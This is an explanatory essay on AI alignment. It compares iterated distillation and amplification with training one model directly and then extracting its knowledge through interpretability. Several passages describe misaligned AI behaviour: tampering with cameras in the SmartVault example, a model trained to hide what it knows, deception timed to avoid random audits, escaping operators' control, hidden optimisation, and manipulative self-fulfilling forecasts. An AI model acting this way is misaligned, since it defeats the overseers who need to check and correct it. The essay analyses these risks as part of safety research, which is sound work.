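# Amplification or Direct Training with Knowledge Extraction: Two Routes to Aligned Superhuman AI

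## The two routes and the problem they address

AI alignment research tries to build AI systems that do what their users want. Most current methods rely on supervision, in which a person or a program judges a system's work and a training procedure adjusts the system to produce more of whatever scored well. This becomes unreliable once the judges can no longer follow the work.

Researchers have proposed two broad ways past that point. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) builds a strong system in small steps, and a team of people and earlier AI models supervises each one. The alternative is to train one powerful model directly and then extract what it has learned, so people can use the knowledge without giving the model control.

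### The supervision problem

Every training method needs a signal that separates good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can check who won. For driving, a person can demonstrate the task or rate someone else's attempt. For setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, there is no good signal, because one person can't do the task or take in enough evidence to judge an attempt at it. It might be possible to judge an economic policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that late.

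The overseer is the person, model or team that judges a model's behaviour during training. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Paul Christiano's ideas that he endorsed as a reasonable account, compares the overseer to a tax auditor who questions a corporation in detail about its spending. Training rewards what the overseer approves, but if the overseer can't understand the model's behaviour, like an auditor who can't follow the books, approval means only that the overseer noticed nothing wrong.

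Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a simple example in an exchange with Christiano that MIRI published. A developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run the program, confirm that it solves cubes, and reward the AI for solutions that take fewer steps. But suppose the program also modulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. It would still pass every test, because the tests measure only how well it solves cubes, and the developer also wanted it to do nothing else. A good engineer might find this trick by reading the code, but could miss one in a design that runs to millions of lines or rests on science the engineer has never seen.

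More reviewers and more time give only limited help in judging an AI's work. In a December 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave the example of an AI that drafts an infrastructure bill. He would find it very hard to tell which of two bills was better, and in the long run he wants AI to help society make such decisions much better than a thousand human readers could. He also discussed when to judge an AI that writes his emails. He could rate an email when he reads it, after his friend replies, or three years later in light of the whole friendship. Later judgements require less foresight from the person but give the system more room to manipulate what the person will eventually look at.

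When designers can't measure what they want, they tend to measure something related to it. Christiano and his co-authors mention user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that learns to raise reported satisfaction may maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is incompetent but still aligned. It would be misaligned if it booked a slower train because it had learned to seek the commission. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes outer alignment, where the training objective is one we would want a model to pursue, from inner alignment, where the trained model actually pursues that objective. Judging a model's behaviour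 more accurately solves only part of the problem, because a model could score perfectly in training and still have learned some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour there. Christiano's extreme case is a system that starts killing people in one decision out of every quadrillion and otherwise behaves well, a flaw that no average over training examples would reveal.

### Two ways to get past the overseer's limits

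IDA is meant to keep the overseer more capable than the model. Amplification means getting better answers than one agent can give, by letting it think longer or by letting many copies split the work. For example, a person with an hour to spare can't do a good job of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design, but they could hand each chapter to a copy of an AI assistant and combine the answers. Distillation then trains one fast model to reproduce what the slow team does, or to produce work that the team judges to be good, so that the new model can answer the risk question in one go. IDA repeats the two steps, and each new model joins the team that supervises the next. In the Rubik's Cube case, the lone engineer would be replaced by a team with enough combined skill, in theory, to account for every line of the program.

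The other route lets the model learn things before people understand them. Developers train one large model on prediction or task reward, without an amplified team supervising each step, and then put what it has learned into a form that people can understand, check and use. This second stage, called knowledge extraction, relies mainly on interpretability, which means methods for finding out what a neural network represents and computes by examining its internals. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of the interpretability researcher's thinking, describes how some image-recognition networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merge the two. Nobody programmed the networks to do this, and researchers discovered it by examining them. In the purest version of this route, microscope AI, people use the model only by inspecting it and never act on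 its outputs.

Extraction is worth attempting only if the model has latent knowledge, which is information it uses internally but does not state. For example, a model that predicts the next frame of a video may work out the positions and speeds of the objects in view but output only pixels. This example comes from the abstract of a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model can also be trained to conceal what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write replies that fit a female user while denying, when asked, that it knew the user's gender.

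### Predictors and agents

"Direct training" can mean training a predictor or training an agent, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. A predictor takes in data and outputs a forecast, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. An agent chooses actions and is trained with rewards for the results. Commercial language models mix the two, since developers usually train them first to predict text and then with rewards for useful behaviour.

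A predictor can be turned into an agent with few additions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its central component is a predictor that takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera would show afterwards. The predictor alone can't do anything to the diamond. The designers then add a search procedure, which runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

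Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine regardless of what happens in the room. People would rate the resulting videos equally well, so the search does not favor the sequences that keep the diamond safe. The danger comes from selecting actions by how their results look, since the predictor itself has not changed. But the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have forecast what the camera would show. It therefore already contains the information people need to reject the bad plan, though they may not be able to extract it.

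An argument against training a superhuman agent may have little force against training a superhuman predictor, and vice versa. The worries about an agent are mainly manipulation and loss of control. A pure predictor reduces these worries without eliminating them, and the main doubt about it is whether people could extract enough useful knowledge. Hubinger's overview accordingly treats the two as separate proposals. One trains an agent by reward and has people check it with interpretability tools. The other, microscope AI, trains a predictor and uses the same sort of tools to verify that the model isn't performing any optimisation, meaning any search for outputs or actions that serve some goal.

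Hubinger doubts that the line between them is sharp. If a model of the world can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?", something inside it is probably searching over actions. A "pure" predictor would have to exclude such questions or answer them safely. It's an open question whether such a predictor would still be as useful as its designers hoped.

### Control and cost

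One requirement for a successful method is corrigibility, the disposition to keep one's operators informed and in control, and to accept correction. A corrigible assistant that isn't sure whether its operator would want an old database deleted asks first, and it stops when told to. Corrigibility is a more modest requirement than getting human values right, because the assistant can be wrong about many things as long as people can still notice and correct its mistakes.

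Competitiveness is how close a safe method comes to the cost, speed and capability of the best unsafe one. Hubinger divides it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. A method that multiplied training costs by ten might fail this test. A method is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Microscope AI has an obvious weakness here, because it improves human understanding, which isn't enough for jobs such as controlling a robot arm.

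Christiano cares about competitiveness because it affects safety. In the Filan interview he imagined an algorithm whose outputs are valuable but also likely to lead to disaster, in both cases for reasons its owner doesn't understand. A cautious owner can refuse to use them, but rivals can then gain the value the owner gave up, and the people most willing to accept the risk end up determining what happens. A safe method does little to prevent this if few developers can adopt it and stay competitive.

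### How the two ideas developed

Christiano set out the amplification approach in a series of online essays from the mid-2010s onward. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his objections, and Christiano answered them point by point. Their exchange remains one of the fullest statements of the disagreement. Later that year, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published a paper that turned the idea into a working training procedure. They tested it on five toy problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human expert.

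Different people developed the extraction route. The best-known case for it is Hubinger's November 2019 account of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. According to Hubinger, Olah complained that people worried about AI safety had largely accepted that the field must build agents. Hubinger warns that the text is his own interpretation and may not match what Olah believes. He also reports that Olah thought microscopes unlikely to be competitive and placed his hopes mostly in other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for faults before release.

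By the end of 2021, Christiano had moved towards the second problem. He was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and told Filan that he hoped to keep a model's useful knowledge of the world and discard whatever intention came with it. ARC's SmartVault report appeared the same month. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced it, identified the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. A model might represent a room as atoms in motion, while its operators want to know whether there is a cat in it. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, reused the example of the diamond and the cameras and addressed how to distinguish a forecast in which the diamond actually stays in place from one in which somebody has tampered with the picture.

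Christiano still wanted people to check a model's reasoning one step at a time with AI help, and in the interview he connected this to his earlier work on amplification. The supervision problem also remained. If people train a model to report what it knows, they reward the reports that they believe. When a human observer would be right, an honest report and a report of what the observer would conclude earn the same reward, so training might produce either habit.

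That worry now looks less hypothetical. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, write that advanced AI systems know a great deal about their environments, possibly far more than their developers or users do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes that a model often has relevant knowledge before its outputs reliably express it, though this conclusion rests on studies of model internals from 2022 and 2023.

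The choice between the two routes, or of some mixture of them, depends on five questions:

1. Can a large team of ordinary reasoners, each working on a small piece of a problem, reach insights that seem to need a genius?
2. If the first model in the chain is aligned, will its successors still be aligned after many rounds of amplification and distillation?
3. How much of what a superhuman model has learned can people get out in a form they can understand and check?
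4. Can anyone train such a model safely in the first place, and then trust what they extract from it?
5. Which route can come close enough to the cost, speed and capability of unsafe methods for developers to use it?

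## The case for amplification

The case for amplification depends on whether each round really leaves the overseer stronger than the model it trains.

### The procedure

IDA begins with a person, H, and a weak model, A[0], that can answer small questions. Every later model comes from the same two steps:

$$A[n+1] = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A[n]))$$

Amplify(H, A[n]) is a team made up of H and copies of A[n]. H receives a question, works out which sub-questions would help, passes them to the copies, and combines their replies into an answer. Distil trains the next model either to predict the team's answers, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification, or to earn rewards from the team.

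Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might compare two designs for a city's public transit system. The results of either design might take ten years to show. Suppose A[0] can report simple facts, such as what a similar tram line cost, but can't compare whole designs.

In the first round, H answers medium-sized questions, such as "Which design will cost more to build?" H asks one copy of A[0] for comparable projects, asks other copies what each project cost, and asks another how this city differs. H then combines the answers into an estimate. H does the same for maintenance and waiting times, and for many other designs in other cities. Training on all these questions and answers produces A[1], which can estimate construction costs in a single step.

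In the second round, H asks the original question. Copies of A[1] compare the two designs' usefulness and total cost, and search each design for risks. H now makes value judgements, such as how far a cheaper line makes up for longer waits in one district. The hope is that A[2] learns to make these judgements as H would while also learning the facts. After training on many such answers, A[2] can compare two designs directly, and it joins the team for the third round.

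The teams that these models stand in for grow quickly. Suppose A[0] contributes nothing and each team consists of H and two copies of the latest model. Then A[1] stands in for one person, A[2] for three and A[3] for seven. In general, A[n] stands in for $2^n - 1$ people, which passes a million at the twentieth round. Nobody has to assemble a million people, because each team includes only one person.

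### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The same loop had already worked in board games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a score for how likely the current player is to win.

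The network starts out random and plays badly. Before each move, however, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulated lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that p rates highly but that it has seldom tried. It uses v to score the positions it reaches. The number of times the search visited each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than p does. The game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

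$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls v towards the actual result, the second pulls p towards the search probabilities, and the last keeps the parameters small. The next search starts from a better network and finds still better moves. In IDA's terms, the search amplifies the network, and training distils the search back into it.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. It scored 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. The network was still much stronger with search than alone, even after learning from the search. IDA likewise needs the team to be more capable than the model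 that learns from it. Yet the network alone came close to the 3,144 scored by AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that had used search to beat the European champion.

The method also works for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version, learned chess, shogi and Go from random starting parameters, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training.

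The loop needs a search that finds something new. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the move the network already ranks highest may generate many positions but little to learn from. An IDA team would have the same problem if H's sub-questions led only to the answer a single copy would have given.

In his 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano explained why he thought AlphaGo Zero mattered for alignment. Most reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's training instead repeats an improvement step until the step changes nothing. If researchers could find an improvement step that preserved alignment, they could run the same loop and get a powerful, aligned system. He added that tree search in pursuit of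 a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but that letting a nearly aligned agent think for longer might.

IDA also faces two difficulties that board games do not. The rules of Go determine who won, even when both players move at random, so every simulated game can give some information about the real objective. With no such rule for comparing transit plans, the only standard is the way H combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this lack of an external objective the key difference between their method and AlphaZero's. DeepMind (2017) also attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength partly to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge, whereas IDA deliberately keeps a person in the loop.

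The other difficulty is alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people usually measure a Go program on a single axis, without distinguishing its alignment from its capability. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that the loop can increase a system's ability, but almost no evidence that it would preserve the system's intentions.

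### Humans consulting HCH

If distillation lost nothing and the rounds went on forever, the recursion would converge to a model A that answers exactly as H would answer with access to A. This imaginary end point is called HCH, or "humans consulting HCH". *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, by Alex Zhu, explains it with a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question as he would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on forever.

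In weak HCH, the copies communicate only by passing questions down this tree and answers back up. Zhu argues that even this could match the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States', since a corporation is roughly teams made of teams. But weak HCH has trouble with tasks that require people to build up knowledge. If Hugh doesn't know calculus, it's hard to see how a tree of Hughs could design a rocket, because each copy starts from scratch with one small question.

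Strong HCH adds direct messages between the copies and a shared memory that all of them can read and write. One Hugh can work out some algebra and leave notes, and thousands of others can build on them until they have worked out calculus. With these additions the Hughs could carry out any computation that a computer can, so the shape of the tree no longer limits them. Christiano usually means the strong version when he writes "HCH". Universality is the separate question of whether ordinary people could use strong HCH to reach any possible conclusion.

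The models IDA produces are not HCH, and Zhu says people very commonly misunderstand the relationship. The training doesn't force a distilled model to think by splitting questions. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree once it has generated the training data, and they expect the model to learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. These shortcuts save time, because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be very inefficient. But since the distilled model need not think the way HCH does, a proof that HCH is safe would not show that the model is safe. The closest thing to HCH in the real procedure is the team during amplification, whose members are mostly copies of an AI assistant. Zhu admits he is still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of a distilled model's thinking.

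### The safety argument

The argument that IDA stays safe is an induction. People can check the first model because it is weak. Suppose that some later model, A[n], is aligned. H and many copies of A[n] form a team that is aligned and more capable than A[n] alone. That team trains A[n+1]. Since the team is also more capable than A[n+1], it can recognise misbehaviour and train it away, so A[n+1] is also aligned and the next round can begin.

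The team stays ahead because distillation loses part of what amplification gained. Zhu describes this as two steps forward and one step back. If A[n] scores 100 on some scale of ability and the team scores 120, the new model might score 110, which is better than A[n] but still below the team that oversees it.

This reasoning relies on six premises:

1. The first model is aligned. Zhu suggests starting with a question-answering system and limiting how long it can reflect, so that it can't do anything dangerous that a person would fail to recognise.
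2. A person with several copies of a model does better than one copy.
3. Aligned copies make an aligned team.
4. The new model is weaker than the team that judges it.
5. The team can find out why the model acted as it did. This is the problem of informed oversight.
6. Training on the team's judgements produces good behaviour on inputs that the team never checked, including rare and hostile ones.

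The claim that teamwork helps has the best support, because it requires only a small benefit. Christiano and his co-authors note that ten copies need only do 10% better than one copy to provide a useful training signal. If distillation lost half of that gain, ability would still grow about 130-fold over a hundred rounds, insofar as ability can be multiplied. Copies of a model also avoid much of what makes human teams difficult. They have no careers or office politics, and they can work in sequence when a task can't be split into parallel parts.

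The claim that aligned copies make an aligned team is much less certain. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views, and another, which doesn't know what that subgoal is for, competently pursues it by counting every view three times. None of the agents meant any harm, but the team is now optimising for the wrong thing. The FAQ lists this as an open problem, along with how to guarantee worst-case behaviour and how to extract useful information from a model's thinking.

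In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and wrote that it had a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces. In the exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objected that he could see no concrete setup in which every part of the scheme works at the same time.

### Why imitation is not enough

The plan for keeping each model in the chain aligned involves more than having it imitate the team before it. Imitation alone would be unreliable over many rounds. If each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

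Zhu's FAQ rejects this reading. Imitation starts the new model's training, but most of the confidence in its alignment comes from fresh oversight. The team rewards the new model for good work on a wide range of tasks, questions it about its reasoning, and penalises any reasoning that looks subversive. Other people or models act as attackers, constructing situations that might lead it to misbehave. Hubinger similarly treats imitation and oversight as separate parts of the proposal. In his version, Amp(M), a person with access to the current model M, checks M at intervals while M learns to imitate Amp(M).

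Fresh oversight in each round can correct errors left over from earlier rounds, so errors need not accumulate. This works only for errors the team can detect. If every copy of A[n] has the same blind spot, the team probably has it too, and A[n+1] can learn it without being penalized.

### Making the team more reliable

Splitting a question into parts tends to multiply errors. If an answer needs ten correct sub-answers and each is right 99% of the time, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. After several rounds of this, the team would be useless as an overseer.

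Reliability amplification means combining agents that are usually right into a group that is right more often. The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80% right. Three independent copies reach a correct majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

With five copies the figure rises to 94.2%. The gain is larger for agents that start out more accurate. A 1% error rate falls to about 0.03% with three independent copies, so a team that votes on each of its ten sub-answers would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. So in principle, voting can remove errors faster than splitting adds them.

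The gain from voting depends on the copies making independent errors, but copies of one network have learned the same things from the same data and will often make the same mistakes. If all copies fail on the same 20% of questions, a vote leaves accuracy at 80% however many copies take part. If each copy is still 80% accurate, but all copies fail together on only 10% of questions and make their remaining errors independently, three copies reach 86.9%, and no number of copies can exceed 90%. Voting also lowers accuracy on any question where each copy is more often wrong than right. If each copy independently has a 40% chance of answering correctly, a majority of three has a 35.2% chance.

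Christiano therefore treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The aim is to shrink the set of questions that could make the whole team "go insane", for example by containing a strangely compelling argument that every copy falls for.

Many tasks also have no single right answer to vote on. If three copies each draft a transit plan, they will produce three different plans, and none will have a majority. The copies would have to discuss the drafts and vote for the ones they approve of, which helps only if aligned copies can recognise a good plan better than chance.

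### Random audits

Thoroughly checking a model's reasoning could take the whole team a long time, so they can't check everything. Zhu proposes auditing the model at random and penalising it heavily when an audit finds deception. He compares this to tax evasion, which people would avoid even at a 1% risk of getting caught if the punishment were terrible enough.

Zhu describes the model as too scared to try. The argument doesn't need fear, because training by reward strengthens whichever behaviour earns more on average. Let G be the extra reward that a model gets from successful deception, and P the penalty when the team catches it. Let q be the chance of an audit and d the chance that an audit detects the deception. If honest behaviour earns nothing extra, deception earns less than honesty on average when

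$$P > G\,\frac{1 - qd}{qd}$$

If auditors check 1% of answers and catch 90% of the deceptive ones they check, the penalty has to exceed about 110 times the gain from deception. If they catch only 10%, it has to exceed 999 times the gain, and if they can't detect deception at all, no penalty is large enough. False alarms raise the required penalty. If auditors wrongly penalise honest work with probability $f$, the condition becomes $q(d - f)P > (1 - qd)G$. If they penalise honest and deceptive work at the same rate, the penalty creates no incentive for honesty. This approach therefore depends heavily on the team being more capable than the model.

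The calculation also assumes that the model will actually be penalised for deception during training. If a model deceives once in a million answers, audits at these rates (1% and 90%) will catch it about once in 111 million answers, so discouraging such rare deceptions would depend on generalisation from other penalties. A model that could predict audits could be honest only when it expected one, and a model that used a single deception to escape its operators' control might never be penalised at all. The case for random audits is strongest for small, frequent deceptions by a model that can't predict the audits.

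### The corrigibility argument

Even with good oversight, a long chain of delegation can distort a goal. If an operator instructs an assistant, who instructs another assistant, and so on for a hundred layers, the last one may be working towards something the operator never wanted. Zhu accepts this, but says Christiano hoped to pass corrigibility down the chain, not a complete picture of human values. Zhu describes corrigibility as close to alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned. A corrigible model can send questions about what its overseer would approve of back up the chain to a person.

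Christiano has two reasons to think corrigibility would survive better than a detailed set of values. First, corrigibility may be simple to learn. A model might need years of data to predict how a city weighs cost against waiting time, but even a rough and partly wrong idea of what users want would be enough to predict that they would object to being killed or manipulated.

His other reason is that corrigibility may be self-correcting. Someone who is very cautious about mistakes wants to learn about new ways of going wrong, and becomes more careful as they learn. A somewhat corrigible model would likewise act to make itself more corrigible. Small errors in one round would then tend to shrink in the next, whereas errors in a fixed list of values would stay or grow.

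If both claims are true, the induction is much stronger, because developers need only get the first model roughly right. But both are intuitions, and nobody in this early work had formally defined corrigibility, let alone proved that training would produce it. Zhu reports Christiano's view that corrigibility might not be safely learnable or might not be robust, and that he would be far more pessimistic about the entire approach if either were so. The argument also needs the model to start with the right motive. A model that imitates caution only because caution earns reward has no reason to become more cautious when the team isn't monitoring it.

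### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn anything without an external objective. They used five toy problems with known answers, so they could measure success. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for H and could split a question into subquestions and combine the answers.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
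| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k repetitions of a fixed shuffle? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
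| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Find the first step, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill one blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The main model, X, was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A second model learned to predict how the hand-written algorithm would split questions and combine answers. It worked with copies of X to produce most of the training data, and X learned to predict the resulting answers. These steps ran in parallel, so X was always learning from answers that a recent version of itself had helped produce. The problems started with 8 elements and grew to 64 as X mastered each size.

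The baseline was ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trained on the correct answers. IDA solved the tasks without ever giving X the correct answers to the full questions. It needed at most modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. The baseline used tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA needed only thousands or tens of thousands of calls to the algorithm. That difference would matter a great deal if a person had to split the questions.

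The training curves for permutation powering also match the safety argument. X was always less accurate than the team it was learning from. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needed X to get several easier answers right. X's ability rose one level at a time, and errors didn't overwhelm it over the six or so levels the task required.

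These results are good evidence that the loop can be stable and can run on a practical amount of compute, but they have little bearing on safety. A hand-written algorithm has no values for X to preserve or lose, and X learned purely by imitation, so the experiments left out the oversight and auditing meant to keep the real system aligned. The paper also says that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. When Zhu wrote his FAQ, the non-profit Ought was collecting evidence on that question from volunteers and workers.

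Later researchers have tested related ideas with language models. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained several weak models on data that people could label, combined their outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and used the combination to supervise a stronger model. They report that the stronger model improved significantly on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. This supports the idea that a group of weak overseers can give a better training signal than one. But the safety argument for IDA requires a team stronger than its student, and here the student was stronger than the models that supervised it.

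## The case for training one model and extracting its knowledge

IDA needs a person who can divide hard problems into parts and a team that stays more capable than the model it trains. Training one large predictor directly needs neither, because developers can compare the model's predictions with data without understanding how it arrives at them. After training, people try to understand what the model has learned. If they succeed, they gain its knowledge without letting it make any decisions.

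### Microscope AI

In Hubinger's version of microscope AI, developers first check that their predictor performs no optimisation, then use the same interpretability tools to find out what it has learned about its data. For example, a hospital might train a model to predict which patients will develop a disease, discover that it relies on a combination of blood results that no doctor had noticed, and run a study to test that combination, without ever using the model to diagnose anyone. *Glyph* (2026) describes an attempt to extract concepts like these from models of clinical data.

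*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah explains the idea with Google Translate, which takes in a sentence and returns a translation. The network behind it has also learned a great deal about languages that no single translation reveals, and a microscope would give access to all of that knowledge. A linguist might use it to study how the network distinguishes formal from informal speech, without translating anything. In an earlier essay, Olah compared looking into a network to looking through a telescope, where the observer learns something about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable.

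Olah commented on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that the post described his views fairly accurately, but he didn't want credit for the idea. He said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced it and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI".

Carter and Nielsen's essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) includes a small working example. Their font tool uses a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. An image of one letter has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but the network generates it from only 40 numbers, written here as a vector z. To find out what the network has learned about boldness, the tool averages z over some bold fonts, averages it over some ordinary ones, and subtracts:

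$$v_{\text{bold}} = \bar{z}_{\text{bold}} - \bar{z}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Adding a little of this vector to the numbers for any other font makes that font bolder. As a capital A gets bolder, the network lowers the bar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly, whereas a program that thickened every line equally would soon fill in the hole at the top. Professional designers make the same adjustments to keep the letter legible. Nobody programmed the network to do this, and someone who had never studied type design could learn the rule by moving a slider.

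People also use the letters the tool draws, so it isn't a pure microscope. Extracted knowledge can also be wrong. Carter and Nielsen describe a similar vector that adds a smile to pictures of faces but also makes them look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures. They say it isn't clear how anyone could be sure of finding every such error.

### The safety argument

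The main safety argument for this route is that training never rewards the model for the effect of its outputs on people. Suppose developers train a predictor on a fixed record of items x₁, x₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the item that actually came next. The record already exists, so no prediction can change it. A prediction that would frighten or flatter its readers gets exactly the score it would get if nobody ever read it. An agent's reward, by contrast, comes after its actions have changed the world. If flattering the overseer raises the reward, training strengthens flattery.

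The researcher Steven Byrnes made a stronger claim in the 2019 discussion under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. He thought the important safety feature of microscope AI was that the system doesn't model the consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. No agent can have this feature, since even a robot vacuuming a floor has to work out what its motor settings will do. A question-answering system could have it, but only if designed that way. Byrnes proposed that developers train a model of the world and build the interface to it separately, so that training never shapes the interface. His post *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* lists this as its first general observation about safety.

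Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from myopia, in which a model chooses each output only for how well it does on the immediate task. He agreed that learning to predict seemed much safer than learning from reward, though he still had concerns. Olah also thought agents trained by reward could go wrong in a much wider range of ways.

Even the weaker claim about rewards depends on the model's forecasts not changing the record it is trained on. Suppose developers publish a model's forecasts of which banks will fail, then train it on what happens. A forecast of failure might start a run on the bank, so that banks fail 99% of the time when the model publishes 99%, and 5% of the time when it publishes 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, and ordinary training treats each outcome as given, so on average it doesn't push the model away from either. A commenter on Byrnes's *Self-Supervised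 Learning and Manipulative Predictions* argued along these lines that training creates no pressure towards manipulative predictions, even if they would make later predictions easier. But near-certain outcomes are easier to predict, so the 99% forecasts have an average loss of about 0.06, against 0.20 for the 5% forecasts. Developers who trained several models and kept the one with the best score would therefore tend to keep one whose forecasts cause banks to fail.

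Inner alignment is still a problem, because a predictor might model the effects of its outputs even though doing so never improved its score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that predictors pose the easiest inner alignment problem that its authors know of, because prediction is such a simple objective. Hubinger, its first author, was more cautious in his 2020 overview, where he cited Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation. That argument concerns an ideal that no computer could reach, and it may not apply to real models. Christiano's argument was one reason Hubinger wanted developers to check for optimisation during training. The check would fail if a model could begin to optimise, and learn to hide it, before developers' tools could detect it.

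Byrnes said in 2019 that it was an open question whether such a model could be trained safely. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he wrote that his first post on building a safe AI purely from prediction wasn't great. The argument about rewards is still a good reason to prefer a predictor to an agent, but it can't show that a particular predictor is safe.

### Reading a network like a program

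Olah is unusual among people who work on AI safety in believing that very thorough interpretability is possible. He compares it to decompiling, which turns a program's machine code back into something a programmer can read. The result for a neural network might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system, which runs to millions of lines, but he expects it to be understandable and faithful to the network. He believes this because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so researchers willing to inspect every neuron could work out what each one does.

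Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what "faithful" meant, since networks compute with continuous quantities and ordinary code mostly doesn't. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, gave the working definition that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without losing accuracy. Researchers could round the weights or delete those that make no difference, but an approximation that captured only the main points wouldn't count. He added that people can understand numerical algorithms too.

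Goh's test compares only results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter test, explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation to match the network's internal activity at every layer. Two programs can sort a list equally well by different methods, and a description of one would pass Goh's test as an explanation of the other but fail the stricter test. Passing Goh's test might be enough for a scientist who wants a better way to forecast disease. But a developer checking for hidden optimisation needs explanatory faithfulness, because a readable program that gives the same answers as the network on every test may lack the part that would cause misbehaviour later.

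Olah also conjectures that interpretability follows a curve as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for instance, each input has one coefficient that shows how much it matters. Somewhat larger models are confusing, which Olah thinks is because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models grow more capable, their concepts become clearer. He found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expects this trend to continue until about human level, after which the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

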